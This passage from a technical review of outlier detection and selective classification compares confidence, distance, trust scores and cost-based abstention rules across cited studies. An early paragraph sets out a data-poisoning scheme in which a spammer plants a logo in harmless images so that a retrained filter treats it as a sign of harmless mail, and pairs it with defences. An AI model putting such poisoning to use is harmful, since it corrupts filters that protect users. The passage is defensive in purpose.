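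### Hostile images and forgotten species

Anyone who can get an input flagged can try to influence the next version of the classifier. Nobody has much reason to do this to a wildlife camera, but spammers have a reason to do it to a spam filter. A spammer could send many harmless images that all carry an unusual logo. Reviewers would correctly label them harmless, and the retrained filter might learn that the logo is a sign of harmless mail. The spammer could then add the logo to spam.

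Checking the labels does not prevent this poisoning attack, since every label is right. Grouping similar images helps, because many images with the same logo form one easily noticed group, and the developer can limit how many training examples come from one group or sender. A test on trusted images before release would catch a general loss of accuracy but miss a weakness that appears only when the logo is present. These precautions make poisoning harder but may not stop it.

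Retraining can also make a classifier worse at recognising old classes. A training set of only flagged images would contain few ordinary warthogs and many warthogs in the dark. Miao and colleagues reduce this risk by also training on the images the classifier was confident about, with their pseudo-labels, and average performance on the old categories did not fall. Performance on a single species can still fall when the average does not, so a developer should compare the old and new versions species by species on a fixed set of expert-labelled images. Yamada and colleagues' system keeps the old score unless the new one is clearly better at accepting ordinary inputs.

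Adding centroids for new classes doesn't move the old ones, but it can still reduce accuracy, because any old-class image closer to a new centroid than to its own will now get the new label.

### How far a limited number of labels goes

Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, measured how much it helps to have a person label a small number of images. The unlabelled images included ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, noisy versions of the same classes, and images from other collections. To choose which to label, they calculated how training on each image with the network's own predicted label would change the network's weights, and favoured images whose effect was unlike that of the ordinary training data. A person then assigned each chosen image to one of the known classes or marked it as none of them. The researchers retrained the classifier on the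 images of known classes and trained a separate outlier detector on the others.

Accuracy on the noisy images was 5.8 percentage points higher than with SCONE, the best earlier method for such mixtures, and the average FPR95 was about 15 points lower. In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) concentrate the labelling where new classes and known classes in new conditions are about equally common. They report that a few hundred labels were enough to beat methods without human help.

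*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that improves outlier detection without retraining. It processes medical images one at a time and requests a doctor's review for at most 5% of them, mostly images close to the threshold. The system stores the features of each reviewed image. It then lowers the outlier score of a later image that looks more like a reviewed ordinary image, and raises the score of one that looks more like a reviewed outlier. If the resemblance is very strong, it makes a larger, fixed correction. The table shows the average FPR95 on four sets of skin and tissue images.

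| Reviews | Correction | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72.6% |
| Random 5% | Gradual only | 71.0% |
| Random 5% | Gradual and fixed | 62.5% |
| Chosen 5% | Gradual and fixed | 60.3% |

Most of the improvement came from how the system used the reviews, and choosing which images to review added only about two points. On one set of tissue images, reviewing random images worked better than reviewing chosen ones, with an FPR95 of 17.9% against 22.4%. Ye and colleagues explain that the chosen images were sometimes so similar that each further review added little, and that grouping similar images could reduce this waste. On one of the skin collections, AUROC levelled off once doctors had reviewed about 1% of the images, and reviewing more than 5% brought little gain.

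The benefit also varied widely, with FPR95 falling by 29 points on the tissue images but by only 2 on a collection with 40 known skin diseases. The experiments used the collections' existing labels in place of doctors' reviews, so the results do not include the mistakes that busy doctors would make.

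## Do outlier flags find the classifier's mistakes?

If a classifier abstains to prevent mistakes, refusing a wildlife image it would have labelled correctly only lowers coverage, even though the image can be worth flagging for retraining. Several research groups have therefore judged outlier scores by the errors they prevent, and the network's plain confidence score has often performed better by that measure.

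### Unusual inputs and wrong labels

Suppose that the dog classifier receives 1,000 photographs, 100 of them unlike its training data.

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 860, such as a husky on grass labelled "Husky" | 40, such as a Labrador on grass labelled "Retriever" |
| Unusual photograph | 60, such as a husky in snow labelled "Husky" | 40, such as a cat labelled "Dachshund" |

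A perfect outlier detector refuses every photograph in the bottom row. This removes only half of the 80 wrong labels, along with 60 correct ones, and lowers the error rate on accepted photographs from 8% to 4.4%. A perfect error detector refuses the photographs in the right-hand column, so it accepts the husky in snow. No errors remain among the accepted photographs, and coverage is 92%, compared with 90% for the outlier detector.

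In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use the term "model scope" for the inputs a model gets right. They argue that developers should judge a monitor, a program that discards unsafe predictions, by how well it detects inputs outside this scope. The scope depends on the model, so if a better network labels more of the snow photographs correctly, more of them are within its scope, even though they are still just as unlike the training data.

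### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested whether outlier detection is a good substitute for error detection. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as ordinary images, and paired each dataset with nine sets of outliers: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the ordinary images, and three with adversarial versions. Running each pairing on two networks gave 54 tests. They then simulated a perfect outlier detector by giving it the true origin of every image.

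Even on images from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It missed every ordinary image that the network had mislabelled. On altered and adversarial images, it missed more errors than on new classes and also refused many images that the network had labelled correctly.

The 93% depends on how many outliers the test contains. One of the networks mislabelled 6.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, or 630 of 10,000. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect outlier detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If it includes only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. In applications where outliers are rare, even a perfect detector would miss most of the mistakes.

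Altered images also make it unclear where outliers begin. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell to 80.4% at twice the original brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. A developer who counts the images at twice the brightness as outliers, and detects them perfectly, rejects about four correct labels for every wrong one, while a developer who counts them as ordinary accepts an error rate of nearly 20%. The images don't determine which choice is correct, but anyone with the true labels can check whether a prediction was wrong.

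Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking at detecting outliers differed from their ranking at detecting errors. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features lie inside the smallest boxes around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching outliers. Thresholds may explain part of this difference. The researchers tuned a threshold for each of the other five monitors to best balance catching its targets with avoiding needless refusals, but Outside-the-Box has no threshold to tune.

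Their results also suggest a simple way to improve such monitors: build the boxes without the training images that the network misclassifies. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of these images tended to lie far from the rest of their class, so they stretched the boxes much as a bad record stretches the data sphere. Leaving misclassified images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of refusals that were justified stayed at about 68%.

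Later work on monitors also aims to detect the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the input came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that use cameras to land, describes outlier detection as "at best, a rough proxy" for detecting errors. It broadens the definition of model scope to the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, so that it can also apply to models that estimate a number.

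### Confidence and distance under different changes

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared confidence, distance and other scores on six image datasets. They tested ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar members of known classes and entirely new classes. In their example, a classifier that separates apes from bears can still correctly label an ape species that was missing from its training data, but it has no correct label for a meerkat or a house number.

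They measured the error rate on accepted inputs and averaged it over all possible thresholds. Suppose a score ranks four predictions from most to least trustworthy, and only the third is wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0%, 0%, 33% and 25%, which average 14.6%. If the score had ranked the wrong prediction last, the average would be 6.3%.

The table shows this average for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the type of network Fort and colleagues used to detect near outliers so well.

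| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar members of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 plus CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 plus house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| House numbers plus digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |
| House numbers plus CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |
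| Camera-trap animals plus species left out of training | 26.7% | 36.0% |

Confidence was better than distance at finding mistakes in every test where the classifier could have given a right answer, and by more than a factor of two for unfamiliar members of known classes. On new classes, distance did slightly better in three of the five tests shown but much worse on the camera-trap animals.

The figures for new classes can be compared only within a row, because they depend on how many outliers the test contains. If half the inputs are outliers, even a score that separates them perfectly has an average error rate of 15%, because the average includes thresholds lenient enough to accept everything. Jaeger and colleagues left mislabelled ordinary images out of these tests to concentrate on the new classes.

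None of the published methods in the comparison beat confidence across the whole range of changes. This is good evidence against using the plain Mahalanobis distance to find errors, but weaker evidence against newer distances, because the comparison did not include the relative distance or the normalised features that have since improved outlier detection.

### How a benchmark can mislead

The usual benchmark for outlier detection gives a method credit for every ordinary image it accepts, including those the classifier gets wrong, so a method loses credit for refusing one of them even though this prevents a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that the outliers in these benchmarks come almost entirely from new classes, although blurred images and unfamiliar members of known classes cause errors too. Even near outliers are a bigger shift from the training data than many that a classifier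 is likely to meet.

Many tests of error detection use AUROC to measure how well a method separates right predictions from wrong ones, but a method can raise this AUROC by making the classifier worse. For example, if a classifier makes 100 subtle mistakes and a change to its training adds 200 obvious ones, the AUROC may rise because most of the mistakes are now easy to recognise.

ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, ranked errors better than a method that averages many runs of the network with some units randomly switched off. But training for the averaging method also made the classifier more accurate, so its average error rate on accepted CIFAR-100 images was lower despite the worse ranking, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

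Rounding can also put softmax confidence at a disadvantage. If one of two logits exceeds the other by 18, the softmax probability is 0.99999998, which standard 32-bit numbers round to exactly 1. A gap of 25 also rounds to 1, so the two predictions tie even though the second was more certain. On CIFAR-10, this rounding reduced the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers to avoid the problem and warn that it may have affected earlier comparisons against confidence in such networks.

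### Do the scores even detect outliers?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also criticise these scores, but accept the goal of detecting inputs from a different distribution. They argue that a classifier trained only on ordinary images is the wrong tool for it. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the network's prediction is uncertain. An input can come from a different distribution even when its features are typical and the prediction is confident.

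In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of outliers. It could not fully separate the harder outliers. They call the remaining error irreducible for any score that uses those features. That is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The result is still discouraging, because a real outlier score has to be built without examples of the outliers.

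Much of the Mahalanobis distance's other error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best detected a given set of outliers raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one set worsened detection of other sets, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing which outliers the classifier will receive.

Confidence did not reliably identify outliers, for two reasons. The network had low confidence on many ordinary ImageNet photographs because they show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. Confidence scores separated these photographs from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network also had high confidence on many outliers. Its confidence was no lower on striped patterns than on ordinary images, and the confidence-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60% across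 14 networks.

A language experiment shows how this criticism differs from that of Guérin and colleagues. Li and colleagues used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, it accepted over 95% of the examples from SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. They count this as a failure because the examples come from a different distribution. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of those pairs correctly, and the acceptance rate alone does not show a failure to prevent errors.

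Several common remedies did not solve the problem either:

- **More data and larger networks.** A very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images still had an irreducible error of over 5% on near outliers.
- **Outlier examples in training.** These improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%, because the network had learned to be unsure about unusual images in general.
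- **An extra class for outliers.** A network learned to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.
- **Measuring uncertainty from lack of data.** This uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, although the number of possible outliers stays the same. In a test with three classes, more training data made outlier detection worse.

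The last result casts doubt on the idea that ambiguity and novelty produce separately measurable kinds of uncertainty. Jaeger and colleagues also found that measures meant to capture lack of knowledge had no particular advantage on new classes.

Modelling the ordinary data more accurately does not necessarily help. Suppose that ordinary readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score based on the exact density of ordinary readings has an AUROC of only 0.86 because it gives −2 and 2 the same value, although nearly all readings near −2 are ordinary. A score that simply increases with the reading has an AUROC of 0.92, but a developer would choose it only if they knew that outliers tend to be high.

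Li and colleagues conclude that methods should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. As the bell curves show, this probability depends on what the outliers are like. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in applications such as self-driving cars the outliers are different each time. They show that distance and confidence are imperfect substitutes for this probability, but they do not explain how to calculate it for outliers that nobody has seen.

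### The case for detecting outliers anyway

If an input's true class is not on the classifier's list, any label it gives will be wrong, so refusing the input always prevents an error. Guérin and colleagues agree that detecting outliers is the same as detecting errors for such inputs. This matters most where unlisted classes are common, as in the skin clinics where about a fifth of recorded cases involved rare diseases. A perfect outlier detector there would prevent many errors without refusing any input the classifier would have labeled correctly.

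Relying on confidence alone is also risky because confidence can be high on inputs far from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues tested on real photographs of recognisable things, so their results provide little evidence about images from a broken sensor or images of random noise.

The defenders' most important argument is that developers cannot measure the error rate on strange inputs in advance, because they would need labelled examples of the inputs that will arrive. Finding that confidence predicts errors well on blurred and darkened photographs does not show that it will do so for a fault nobody has thought to test. Developers need only ordinary examples to set an outlier threshold based on a false-alarm rate.

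This argument has a weakness, because the share of strange inputs that an outlier score will catch is as unknown as the error rate. It does support caution about inputs for which there is no evidence of whether the classifier is right or wrong. The classifier may label the husky in snow correctly, but a developer who has never tested it on winter photographs has no good reason to expect that. Once the developer has labelled several hundred winter photographs and found the classifier right on 95% of them, there is little reason to refuse such photographs for being unusual.

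Tests of error detection can include outliers, and Guérin and colleagues recommend that they do, though researchers had rarely done this. Such a test penalises a monitor for accepting a cat that the classifier labelled a Dachshund, and also for rejecting a correctly labelled husky.

### Comparing distances to two classes

Ruggieri and Pugnana list several attempts to combine the refusal of ambiguous inputs and outliers, a task that some researchers call unknown detection. An older score, the trust score, uses distance to look for wrong labels directly. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

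trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The program removes the most isolated training points, then measures each distance to the nearest remaining point of the class. A score below 1 means some other class is closer than the predicted one, which suggests a mistake.

The two squares of the eight-point example can serve as a "left" class and a "right" class. The table gives the trust score when the classifier predicts "left".

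| Input | Distance to left class | Distance to right class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.41 | 7.07 | 5.0 |
| (5,1) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.0 |
| (−3,1) | 3.16 | 11.05 | 3.5 |
| (−20,1) | 20.02 | 28.02 | 1.4 |
| (−1000,1) | 1000.0 | 1008.0 | 1.01 |

The input (−3,1) lies outside the data but clearly on the left, so its high score is reasonable if the aim is to find errors. A plain distance score gives (5,1) and (−3,1) the same value because it ignores which class is nearby. Ignoring the class was the main weakness of the distance measures that Klingspohn and colleagues tested on molecules.

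As an input moves away from all the data, its trust score approaches 1. Let d be its distance to the predicted class and D the largest distance between any two training points. Going to another class by way of the predicted one adds at most D to the journey, and by the same reasoning the other class cannot be more than D closer. The trust score therefore lies between

1 − D/d and 1 + D/d

and both limits approach 1 as d grows. In the example D is 10.2, so at a distance of 1,000 the score is within about 0.01 of 1.

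The trust score cannot distinguish a remote input from one halfway between two classes. With a threshold of 2, a classifier declines both (5,1) and (−1000,1), but it accepts (−7,1), which is 7 away from the nearest training point. With a threshold of 1, it accepts even (−1000,1). A developer who expects outliers needs a separate limit on the distance to the predicted class.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the classes are separated well enough and there are enough training data, a high trust score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. This result does not guarantee that the score will find every mistake, because even the best possible classifier makes some where classes overlap.

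In experiments on five tables of measurements, each with three types of classifier, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. For photographs, the score gave little or no improvement, and the paper describes the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. The test examples came from the same collections as the training data, so the experiments do not show how the score handles outliers.

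### A rule with a cost for each mistake

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out the best way to combine confidence with evidence that an input is an outlier. They set a penalty of *a* for refusing an ordinary input, *b* for accepting an outlier and 1 − *a* − *b* for mislabelling an ordinary input. The developer can lower *b* if outliers are rare.

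Let p be the probability of the likeliest label if the input is ordinary. Let r be the density of outliers at that point divided by the density of ordinary inputs. For each unit of ordinary density, answering has an expected cost of (1 − a − b)(1 − p) for a possible wrong label plus b × r for a possible outlier. Abstaining costs a. The classifier should therefore abstain when

(1 − a − b)(1 − p) + b × r > a

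If b is 0, this is Chow's rule with a penalty of a/(1 − a). If a and b add up to 1, mislabelling an ordinary input carries no penalty, and the rule depends only on the density ratio. If outliers are also equally likely everywhere, r is high wherever ordinary inputs are rare, so the rule becomes Dubuisson and Masson's density threshold.

Suppose that a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, so that mislabelling an ordinary dog costs 0.6.

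| Photograph | p | r | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on grass | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.021 | Answer |
| Dog between Labrador and Retriever | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.195 | Abstain |
| Cat that resembles a Dachshund | 0.99 | 2 | 0.606 | Abstain |
| Husky in snow | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.120 | Abstain |

For the husky in snow, the possible wrong label and the possible outlier each contribute 0.06. Neither alone would justify abstaining, but their sum exceeds 0.1. The rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold that rises with the density ratio r. To answer, the classifier needs a confidence of at least 0.83 when r is 0 and 0.93 when r is 0.2. When r exceeds one third, it always abstains.

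This is why a fixed confidence threshold can fail badly. The best rule adds the two penalties, whereas SIRC, an earlier method, multiplies a confidence score by an outlier score.

Estimating r is difficult. Narasimhan and colleagues' simpler method uses an existing outlier score instead. In their main tests, the score was either the length of the feature vector or a residual, which measures how much of the vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Another version trains the network on unlabelled inputs collected while the classifier is in use, which include both ordinary inputs and outliers.

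That version has to correct for the ordinary inputs in the mixture. If 90% of the collected inputs are ordinary and the mixture is 1.1 times as dense as the ordinary data at a given point, then r is (1.1 − 0.9)/0.1 = 2. When outliers are rare, a small error in the estimated share of ordinary inputs can change r substantially. If the true share were 95%, r would be 3.

The researchers tested the simpler method on ImageNet mixed with an equal number of outliers. The table shows the average penalty for accepted inputs (lower is better) across all abstention rates, where accepting an outlier carries three times the penalty of mislabelling an ordinary image.

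| Outliers | Confidence alone | Combined with feature length | Combined with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O (chosen to be difficult) | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

The combined rule beat confidence on five of eight sets of outliers when it used the residual, but did worse than confidence on all eight when it used feature length. The rule is optimal only if its inputs are accurate, and a poor estimate of r can make the results worse than leaving r out. Li and colleagues also found that adding a Mahalanobis score to a confidence score did not consistently improve outlier detection.

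Training on collected inputs worked well when they included outliers like those in the test. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary images and photographs of places as the outliers, the average penalty fell from 0.338 for confidence alone to 0.199, although only 10% of the collected inputs were outliers. When the collected outliers were random images and the test outliers were house numbers, the penalty was 0.289. The simpler method with the residual achieved 0.205 without any outlier examples.

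The rule applies the full cost b to every accepted outlier, even one that the classifier labels correctly. A developer who cares only about errors can multiply b by the share of those outliers that the classifier mislabels. For cats that share is 100%, so nothing changes. If tests on labelled winter photographs show that the classifier mislabels 10% of huskies in snow, the outlier part of the cost falls from 0.06 to 0.006. The total cost is then 0.066, and the classifier should answer.
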